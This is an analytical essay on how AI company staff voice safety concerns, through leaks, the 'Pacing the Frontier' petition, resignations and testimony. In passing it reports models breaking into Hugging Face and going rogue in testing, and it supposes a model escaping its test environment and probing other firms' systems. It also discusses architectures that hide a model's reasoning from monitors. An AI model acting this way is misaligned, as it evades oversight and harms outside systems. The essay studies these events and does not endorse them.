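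That explanation is incomplete. A contract can stop an employee from revealing a test result, but not from using public facts to explain, step by step, how they think things will go wrong. Platformer preferred a 165-page paper that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published on the same day. Its hypotheses were no easier to test, but it set out a path from existing models to much more powerful ones, and readers could disagree with particular steps. Many dissenters who can't share their evidence don't explain their reasoning either, although they could.

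The suspicion of hype is more damaging because it concerns the speaker's motive, and so pushes the ratio towards 1. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (October 2026), Jones wrote that Jacob Coxon gave little detail and no evidence when he quit Anthropic. Jones called exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of the technology "criti-hype". In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), Tenbarge described a billionaire campaign to profit from panic, and noted that Coxon had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. The advocacy group Public Citizen attributed the industry's warnings to a "PR machine" working overtime because the companies had lost public support.

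Jones has a point about Coxon's evidence, and a few weeks isn't long to learn what goes on inside a company. Jones is less convincing in saying that there is no evidence at all that AI will speed up its own development, given how much of Anthropic's code its models already write.

The hype theory explains some warnings better than others. A company preparing to sell shares might be glad to hear its engineers say "Our technology may be powerful enough to end the world," because that makes the product sound impressive. The theory is less able to explain an employee saying "My employer is gambling with your life." Even criticism doesn't prove a pure motive, since staff own shares and an established company can gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals. Still, a listener should give more weight to warnings that embarrass the speaker's own company.

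Private statements are better evidence than public ones. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that one employee, writing in an Anthropic group chat after Coxon's resignation, said of the warning, "It's just public-facing now". People who write to a dozen colleagues aren't running a publicity campaign. The message also weakens the objection that Coxon was a newcomer, since it shows that others at the company agreed. But the chat became public only through a leak, and without the leak the dissenters would have lacked their best reply to the charge of hype.

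Listeners who can't tell what motivates a speaker can still take the warning seriously. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future told the public not to trust the industry's leaders, but to believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous and to demand strict regulation.

### What colleagues learn from each other

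An opinion can also change what other insiders do, and here it may achieve something that a leaked document can't.

The political scientist Michael Chwe, in his 2001 book *Rational Ritual*, explained why people who want to act together need common knowledge. Even if everyone privately agrees, nobody wants to go first unless each person knows that the others agree and that the others know it too. Private chats are a poor way to create common knowledge, because each participant knows only what was said in their own chats. A public list of names creates it at once. Jeff Klingner of Google gave this as the reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier", writing that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies, and in both China and the United States, see that everyone else also thinks they need to slow down.

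People often hide what they think to avoid disapproval, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). When people keep quiet or go along with the majority, everyone mistakes this for agreement, so an organisation can look united when most of its members have doubts. It can also change quickly, because each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. *You Should Come to The AI Protest* similarly warns that if all the worried employees stay at home to protect their standing, nobody is left to voice those worries in public.

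People can misrepresent their views by signing a statement as well as by keeping quiet. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner, who didn't sign, later said there had been pressure to sign. Mowshowitz concluded that if people signed to protect themselves, nobody can know how many believed what they signed. The same caution applies to any statement that the chief executive signs before the staff do.

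A leaked test report can't show what colleagues think of it. An anonymous newspaper quotation that "many researchers are worried" isn't much better, because a worried researcher who reads it still doesn't know who the others are.

### Can staff speak without a breach?

Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding the outside evaluator METR, wrote in a 2024 comment reprinted in *OpenAI #8* that confidentiality agreements prohibit any criticism based on something the person observed internally. If that is right, an engineer who lost confidence in the company after seeing a bad test result couldn't say so, even without mentioning the test.

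Few people in the industry have acted as if it were right. In the same month, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised the "Right to Warn" letter. He wrote that staff had always been free to worry about AI in public, with the support of company leaders, as long as they didn't share confidential information. He said a narrower text about discussing risk without confidential material would have been enough. Two years later he signed "Pacing the Frontier", which contains no confidential information.

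Mowshowitz doubted that sharing confidential information was the only red line, because OpenAI's current staff didn't talk in public as if they could express views like his. Aschenbrenner's account of being fired supports this doubt. He says he removed the confidential parts of a planning document before sharing it with outside researchers, and that OpenAI objected to one line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. This is only his account, but even a careful employee can't be sure that the company will agree about what is confidential.

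Non-disparagement agreements are a clearer obstacle. The ban on criticism in OpenAI's old exit contracts would have lasted indefinitely (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), though OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce it. Someone bound by such terms cannot safely criticise that company, but they might still criticise the industry in general.

Barnes also listed pressures that have nothing to do with contracts. A company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, apply its confidentiality rules to them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Giving a general opinion can therefore be risky even when it breaks no promise. An opinion about a particular company decision is riskier, because the reasons behind the decision are more likely to be secret.

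### What a leak costs

The report about Astra did some good. The technique it described, known as "recurrent depth" or "looped Transformers", runs a model's internal calculations through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. AI companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading their models' written reasoning, and some safety experts feared that the technique would hasten the day when nobody could do this, according to Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models.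 Because of the leak, outsiders could ask before the model's release whether OpenAI was meeting the standard he had proposed.

The article also did harm, according to people who shared the experts' fear. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, had been trying to get companies to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source and wrote that the article had "undermined our own work on cross-company limits". They had a reason to stress the harm, since they were answering rumours that they had caused it, and they didn't explain how the article had done so. But the claim is plausible, because rivals can negotiate over a secret design only if they trust one another not to leak it, and Balesni's part of the work involved constant contact with people outside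 OpenAI.

Leaking also damages trust inside a company. Achiam warned the signatories of the 2024 letter that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought the staff might later expose what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had actively sought her views on launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that staff can object without losing their colleagues' trust, but it doesn't address the fear of leaks, because she raised her concerns directly with colleagues. OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work" (Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*).

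Companies that fear leaks tell fewer people, since each additional person makes a leak more likely. The AI company Conjecture calculated this effect in *Conjecture internal infohazard policy*, its rules for information that could be dangerous if it spread. If each of 30 employees is 99% likely to keep every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. But when fewer people see a problem, fewer can recognise it. Tighter secrecy would make leaders miss warning signs more often, as OpenAI's leaders did in July 2026 with the messages between its agents.

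AI companies have to guard against spies, whatever their staff think about talking to journalists. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, and that some employees feared foreign governments could easily obtain them. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against a former OpenAI engineer, accusing him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Every leak to the press also strengthens the managers who want to restrict access, and it is hard to design a rule that stops a spy from reading a file but lets a worried engineer on another team see it.

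Public dissent can also do harm. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that talk of an AI apocalypse may be worsening political violence against the tech industry. In April 2026 a man who had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. His comment doesn't show that he got this belief from a researcher's statement, and most of the rhetoric Abrams quotes comes from executives and a film trailer. The risk of violence is a reason for staff to choose their words carefully, but it would justify silence only if the danger they describe were much smaller than they think.

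### Speed, a broken promise and a hidden danger

Which course is best depends on what the employee wants outsiders to know. Three situations show the difference.

Public dissent suits an employee who thinks the industry is moving too fast, because the disagreement is about how to weigh facts that are largely public. A leak would add little to the argument and would damage trust. A report to an authority would probably lead to no action, because no law limits the pace of AI research. Nobody has to respond to public dissent, but people can ignore a leaked document too. Juliette Powell of New York University told TechRepublic in 2024 that employees' open letters "don't amount to much without the support of the public". Powell thought that opinion articles, pressure on company boards and withholding investment might work better.

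Suppose a company has publicly promised to test every model for six weeks, and an employee knows that the latest one was tested for only two. Outsiders would learn less from hearing the employee say "I don't trust my company's safety testing" than from learning that fact, because staff at a company that kept its promise might say the same thing. The company could also deny the opinion without lying about anything specific. Jacob Hilton, who signed the 2024 letter, argued that the public has no good way to tell whether an AI company is keeping its voluntary commitments. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way the public, regulators and even AI workers might find out whether it is.

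OpenAI said publicly that it would devote 20% of its computing power to the work of its "superalignment" team, which was trying to find ways to control AI more capable than people. Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, later said that the company had broken this commitment. Outsiders couldn't have worked that out from how worried the team sounded in public, because they couldn't see how OpenAI divided up its computing power.

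The better course is a confidential report to a regulator or outside evaluator, if one has the power to inspect the records. That body can check the fact, and trade secrets stay out of the press. An internal hotline is weaker because the company would be judging its own conduct, and Saunders argued that concerns should not depend on trusting a company to handle them by itself. An employee can still dissent by calling publicly for independent checks on every company's testing promises, as long as they would make the same demand if their own company had kept its word. If no outside body will look, a leak limited to the broken promise may be the only way for the public to learn of it.

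When a danger is hidden and close, people need the specific facts within days to act on it. If an engineer discovered that an unreleased model had been getting out of its test environment and probing other companies' systems, and that managers had decided to carry on, a signed statement that AI is moving too fast would be almost useless. It might raise a legislator's estimate of the chance that development is too fast from 20% to 43%, but even a legislator who was certain of it wouldn't know which model to stop or which companies to warn.

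An authority that can act quickly should be told first, because it can order a halt or alert likely victims without telling attackers how the model got out. This assumes that such an authority exists and will respond. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring told the people with the most power to fix it, but the executives went ahead anyway. Their warning looks more convincing in hindsight, since nobody has counted the false alarms inside AI companies. But an outside body with the power to demand the test records could have investigated without first deciding whom to believe.

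If no authority will act in time, a leak can give outsiders facts they need that public dissent can't provide. It should disclose no more than the danger requires. For example, telling other companies that the model has reached outside systems, and what signs to look for, lets them check their own networks. Publishing the method it used to escape could help someone else repeat the attack.

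## Signing joint statements

Signing a joint statement takes an employee a few minutes, reveals no secrets, and puts their name beside those of colleagues who might otherwise have kept quiet. The main example from the AI industry is "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The statement is three paragraphs long, and more than a thousand people at rival companies had signed it by the day of publication.

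### From a draft to a list of names

Outsiders will read a joint statement differently depending on who drafted it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the same remarks as crediting OpenAI researchers. If researchers helped in a personal capacity, the text is closer to dissent than if the company's policy staff did. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes described Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, as central to the effort.

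Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic then passed the draft to one another and shared it with staff at Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*. Bloomberg had heard about the petition before it was public. Organisers have to expect the press to find out early, because a petition that needs hundreds of signatures must be shown to hundreds of people, any of whom can talk to a reporter.

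A statement like this has little credibility unless the signatories work where they say they do. The organisers asked people to confirm their employment through a work email address or send other proof, such as a photograph of a staff badge, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). A badge photograph is better for anyone whose employer might object, because a confirmation sent to a work address passes through the employer's mail system.

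Verifying signatories takes time. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built an email verification system before it launched a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but it still fell behind on verification. New signatories couldn't find their names on the list, and one supporter reported hearing that the organisers seemed untrustworthy. Public attention to a statement peaks in its first days, so a name added a week late is much less useful.

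"Pacing the Frontier" let people choose whether to show their names, and almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories did not. akrolsmir's copy of the list shows them as "Anonymous" followed by a company. That label hides someone well at Google, but at a small start-up it could narrow the possibilities to a handful of people. One well-known OpenAI employee appears as Roon, his social media pseudonym. According to Mowshowitz, Roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler". The organisers also put the chief scientists and founders at the top, where journalists would see them first.

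As with the "Right to Warn" letter, nobody can question the anonymous signatories. In some petitions, every signatory is anonymous. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, reported that more than 1,000 employees, all unnamed, had signed a letter to Amazon's chief executive that year about the harm they expected from the company's AI plans. Readers have to rely entirely on the organisers' count for such a petition.

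### Why nobody wants to sign first

An employee who fully agrees with a statement may still not want to be the only one to sign it. In a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten employees all agree with a petition, but each has a threshold, the number of names they need to see on it before they will sign. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs first, which leads the employee with a threshold of 1 to sign, and so on until all ten have signed.

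If the second person is slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, and everyone else is the same as in the first group, the petition ends with a single signature. The boldest employee signs, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two names. All ten agree with the petition, but a manager who looked at it would probably conclude that nine of them disagreed.

An organiser can solve this by collecting names privately and promising to publish them only once they reach a set number, say three. The boldest employee signs. The two employees with a threshold of 2 can also sign safely, because their names will appear only beside two others. The organiser now has three names and publishes them. The employee with a threshold of 3 sees three names and adds a fourth, the next adds a fifth, and so on until all ten have signed.

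The number of signatures required for publication matters. If the organiser had promised to publish at two, employees with a threshold of 2 would have risked appearing beside only one other person, so they would not have signed and the count would have stayed at one. A requirement of ten would work for this group, but if one person changed their mind, the other nine names would go unpublished.

"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 names when it appeared, so nobody had to stand alone in public. This gave much the same benefit as waiting to publish until a set number of people had signed, whether or not the organisers had planned to do so. People's willingness to sign depends on who else has signed as well as how many. An Anthropic engineer who saw Dario Amodei's name near the top had less to fear than one who saw a thousand strangers' names.

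Private collection moves the risk from the signatories to whoever keeps the list. A hostile employer or a court can demand the list, and a careless organiser can lose it. In its notes on private petition technology, Ethereum IPTF identifies this as the weak point of workplace organising lists where staff face retaliation. It points to cryptographic methods that let people prove they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. These would protect anonymous signatories even from the organiser, though an organiser who wants to publish names later would still have to learn them.

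Researchers could also use conditional promises to organize something more demanding than a signature. Each might pledge to stop work on more capable models for a few months, provided that enough of their peers at every frontier company made the same pledge. As with a conditional signature, the pledge would take effect only once enough people had joined, but it would be much harder to keep, and a researcher who stopped work would have to trust people at rival companies to stop too.

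### One request, carefully worded

"Pacing the Frontier" opens with concerns about automated AI research and the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. It then makes a single request, that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development across the industry.

They did not ask anyone to slow down now, propose a law or set a deadline. As Huxiu pointed out, they also did not say what should trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it. This was a deliberate change from the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and many others asked every laboratory to stop training its most powerful models for six months. No laboratory stopped, and Musk founded his own AI company.

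People with very different views could sign the same text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That fits Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. But his colleague Leo Gao compared the race to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

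Mowshowitz admired the drafting, noting that the signatories asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be. He thought a more explicit text would have lost signatures. This is plausible, but the only way to check would be to offer the same people a stronger version.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thought the statement compromised too much. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that ordinary readers would take it to mean that models sometimes escape from tests, while many signatories meant that future AI might wipe out humanity. The signatories open by saying that a much better future is possible but not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers describing a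 bridge that might collapse as a possible improvement to people's commutes.

Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought it should be. He has a good case for petitions to governments, since officials are more likely to notice a thousand signatures than a precise paragraph with fifty. But a government can satisfy an ambiguous request without changing much. An administration that set up a working group on how to verify what data centres are doing could truthfully say it had done what the signatories asked, even if development never slowed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed but saw a different risk. He warned in his comment that bad implementation could make things worse, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*.

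The comments let signatories explain what they meant by signing a text that other people had written. The website labels these comments as personal opinions that don't necessarily represent any company. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a comment, and the public knows only that the rest could accept the shared wording.

### How many signed, and what the others may think

Most signatories joined before the list became public. Stan (2026) reports the launch-day total in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The website soon showed 1,171, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day after the launch, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. In the autumn Jasmine Wang, then still at OpenAI, wrote of having signed with "1385 others". About 190 people joined in the first five days, and only about 60 more by the time of Wang's post.

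Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Supported the petition |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Supported the idea of pacing |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Gave a neutral statement |

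These shares are rough. LinkedIn's count of OpenAI's staff is probably too high. If the true figure is between the 4,500 it had in March and the 8,000 it planned for the end of the year, 350 signatures would be 4% to 8% of the staff. Google's total of 10,219 is too low, because it is far smaller than the whole company and the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other divisions. Huxiu's estimate that about one in four Anthropic employees had signed is too high, because the company had more than 5,000 staff and 533 signatures at the time.

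Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies. That would mean the companies had about 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total, but Trask found more than 26,000 on LinkedIn at three of them. The share among researchers may well be higher than Wang's guess, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior technical people. The list also includes a recruiter, several salespeople and a content producer, however, so dividing all the signatures by the number of researchers would exaggerate that share.

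On any of these estimates, about nine in ten employees did not sign. This doesn't show that they opposed the statement, or that they supported it but were too frightened to sign. Some may never have received the draft, some will have thought it too weak, and others don't sign petitions about anything. The example of the ten employees does show, however, that fear can keep supporters from signing.

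The likely reasons for not signing differ between companies. At Anthropic the chief executive had signed and the company had publicly endorsed the text, so fear of punishment can't explain much of the silence. Most of the roughly 90% who didn't sign there probably disagreed, didn't care enough or didn't see the point. At Meta, where the chief executive was arguing in public against this sort of proposal, fear is a better explanation. After the launch, national press coverage made it less likely at every company that staff hadn't heard of the petition, yet few people added their names. A secret ballot of randomly chosen staff would measure opinion much better than any petition, because it would include people who would never volunteer their views.

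### Was it dissent?

"Pacing the Frontier" is an unusual case of public dissent because the management of two leading companies agreed with it. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic announced its support on social media the same day. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work on pacing led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

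Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, so its engineers were repeating company policy when they signed. OpenAI's position was less clear to its staff because the company said nothing publicly about the petition while it was circulating, although Altman's later remarks suggest that people who knew about the drafting had little reason to worry.

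At Meta, by contrast, senior leaders favored different approaches. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed and wrote that AI was advancing at a rate society might not be ready for. On the same day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published a Wall Street Journal article which, in Huxiu's account, called it dangerous to believe that AI is only safe if very few people control it. Meta declined to comment to CNN. Zuckerberg didn't mention the petition in the passages Huxiu quotes, and someone could consistently want both wide access to AI and a way to slow it down. Still, the 62 Meta employees on the launch-day list were taking a public position that their chief executive did not share, which makes their signatures better evidence of conviction than most of Anthropic's 533.

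Google's staff were somewhere in between. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the company said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry standards body two weeks earlier but was not among the prominent signatories at launch. SpaceXAI was the only leading company whose absence Mowshowitz found conspicuous.

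Even at Anthropic and OpenAI, signatories could be dissenting from the industry's course, because their companies said that pacing might become necessary but kept accelerating. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its own research, while Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down. An employee who signs a statement that management also supports can still use it later, by asking in public why the company is not acting on it. By December, the signatories' view had become close to official policy. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day that month.

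### Futile or self-serving

Some critics thought the petition would achieve nothing. Washenko (2026), in *AI Company Employees Petition US Government For Regulation*, treated it as a gesture the signatories must have known was futile. There was some reason for doubt, since they were asking one government to organise something that would need China's cooperation. But the US government could already hold back a single company's model, if clumsily. In the preceding two months, as Nolan notes, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The government lacked a way to slow every company together and check that they had complied, and the signatories asked it to help build one.

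John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, also had a reason to sign that didn't depend on the US government acting. He wrote that the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for it voluntarily.

Others suspected the companies' motives. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted by Huxiu, asked whether the leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had just caught up with the best American ones. A think-tank scholar said that the signatories were free to slow themselves down but that their demand for global limits on everyone else was intolerable. Broader suspicion of the companies lasted into the autumn. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*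 (2026), an Associated Press report, cited experts and former government evaluators who said that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. They were discussing the companies' rhetoric in general, not the petition.

The commenter's theory does not fit the dates well, because nearly eight weeks before the petition, when Kimi K3 was not yet a rival, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause. But a leading company does have an incentive to support a rule that slows all companies equally, since it would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it took effect. The petition also required nothing of the signatories' employers in July. If it had asked those companies to hold back a particular model, it would have been much harder to dismiss as self-interest, but far fewer people would probably have signed it.

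### Lessons from other statements

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition among scientists on the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb. Seventy people at its Chicago laboratory asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Because the project was secret, Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it back for days, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. For AI staff, this would count as an internal objection rather than public dissent. Organisers can avoid such delays by choosing a route to the recipient that their opponents can't block. AI staff can also publish their opinion, which Szilard couldn't have done without revealing that the project existed.

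The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement drew wide support with a single sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, along with many of their staff and leading academics. The statement made the danger respectable to talk about, but it contained no specific request, so its signatories could keep building larger models without contradicting it. "Pacing the Frontier" is less simple because it includes a request.

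In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it, so signatories from those companies were openly disagreeing with their employers. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. A specific request to one person with a deadline attracts fewer signatures, but everyone can see whether it succeeded. It will be harder to tell whether the US government has granted the request in "Pacing the Frontier".

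In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the military use of AI, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a letter asking their own employers to adopt limits like Anthropic's. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that early on the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, some of them anonymous. Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed. Signing was still clearly an act of dissent, because the letter asked the people who could grant the request to change course.

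## Speaking and resigning in one's own name

Unlike the signers of a joint statement, an employee who speaks alone chooses every word but lacks safety in numbers. The options range from a comment on a specialist forum to a resignation reported on the evening news. They differ in who has to approve them, how many people hear them, and how much control the speaker keeps.

### Who has to approve it

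Few people have publicly described how an AI company decides which staff may talk to the press. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, did so in 2025 in an online discussion about whether researchers like him should speak out more. He was giving his own view of how large, cautious companies in any industry behave, not quoting Google's rules.

Nanda says a company lets employees give interviews and go on podcasts only while it trusts them not to produce an embarrassing headline. Employees may hold alarming views as long as they are careful about expressing them in that role. Communications staff often insist on the right to edit a podcast before release, and hosts have a reason to agree because the company may not send another guest to a show that annoys it. Speakers also learn to use terms that are hard to turn into a headline, such as Nanda's example of "self exfiltration" for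 a model escaping from a data centre.

Companies are less strict about social media than about interviews. Nanda thought that giving an interview without permission was a much more serious offence than posting something sharp that went viral. There is a good chance that nobody at the company will notice an obscure post or podcast. If someone causes trouble, the company usually stops giving them permission, perhaps after a warning. He could imagine a company firing someone who kept going on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things, but he wasn't sure it would even then, partly because firing people is difficult, especially in Europe.

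This arrangement can lead staff to moderate what they say publicly even if no one threatens their jobs. A researcher who wants to give more interviews has a reason to hold back in the current one. Nanda concluded that audiences should assume anyone speaking publicly from inside a large company is not fully speaking their mind, and he regretted that people might draw the wrong conclusions from his own podcast appearances. A researcher's calm tone in a company-approved interview is therefore weak evidence that they are unworried.

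His model may fit other companies less well. A start-up may have no communications department, or its founder may take a critical post personally. At-will employees also have no right to such tolerance. Some people hold back even when no rule requires it. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled in the same discussion being scared of angering people enough to get fired, despite not much minding whether they stayed at OpenAI.

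Company rules differ, but the usual pattern for someone who still has the job looks roughly like this:

| Form | Who has to approve it | Who controls the words | Who hears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Usually nobody | The speaker, until others quote it | Anyone from a few followers to many millions |
| Forum comment | Usually nobody | The speaker, who can also answer critics at length | Few people, but many of them in the field |
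| Podcast | Communications staff | The host, and often the company | The show's audience, at length |
| Press interview | Communications staff | The reporter and editors | The outlet's readers, in a few quotations |
| Opinion article | Often communications staff, and always an editor | The speaker, though editors usually write the headline | General readers and policymakers |
| Testimony | The committee, and perhaps the employer | The speaker at first, then whoever asks the questions | Lawmakers, and anyone who reads the record |
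| Public resignation | Nobody | The speaker, until others quote it | Anyone from a few followers to many millions |

A company's press office no longer controls what employees say after they leave, but contracts can still restrict them. William Saunders, one of the "Right to Warn" signatories, had accepted a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI to keep the right to sell his shares. He told TIME in 2024 that giving the interview might cost him "vested equity worth millions of dollars", although the company had said it did not intend to enforce the agreement.

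An opinion article has more room for reasons than a post does. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, used one in The Atlantic in autumn 2026 to explain why he had left. According to *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this approach was becoming too dangerous as its models grew more capable. His evidence included OpenAI's failure to stop its AI going rogue during testing, which the company had already disclosed. Readers could also assess for themselves his proposal that AI companies should run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

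Testimony gives the speaker the least control. A witness writes the opening statement, but lawmakers choose the questions, and declining to answer one can be revealing. Witnesses may also choose to go beyond dissent to something closer to whistleblowing. Saunders did so in September 2024, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

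### The week of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dated the posts to a Monday, while TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) and The Irish Times dated them to Tuesday. Tuesday is almost certainly right. The copy of the first post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows a time of 12:04 am on 9 September. If that is Coordinated Universal Time, it was 5:04 pm on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco, where Coxon was based.

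Most of what Coxon wrote was judgement or prediction. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that AI would soon be able to "hack anything". He thought a temporary ban on improving models might become necessary, but he was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the posts at length.

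Coxon also described the companies. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He added that executives and senior researchers who chose sensible-sounding words for the press told him privately that they were afraid. That last claim comes closest to disclosure, because he was reporting what colleagues had told him. But he named nobody and gave no date, and many senior people had already signed public warnings, so readers learned little that they could attribute to any one person.

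Some of what Coxon said in interviews made the posts less damning. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. A reader who saw only "Neither company is acting responsibly" could easily have supposed that he had witnessed misconduct there, and the word "whistleblower" in the headline encourages that mistake.

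In the interview, Coxon also said he had spent four months at Anthropic, not the six weeks that some critics had given, and he was comparing two companies after three years in the industry. On the doubts about his motives, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest in AI through his OpenAI shares, but he accused OpenAI as well and said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

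Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, replied within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He could vouch for what his colleagues believed, but the estimate was his own. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than that comparison suggests, because it covers only the next decade, while the survey question had no deadline.

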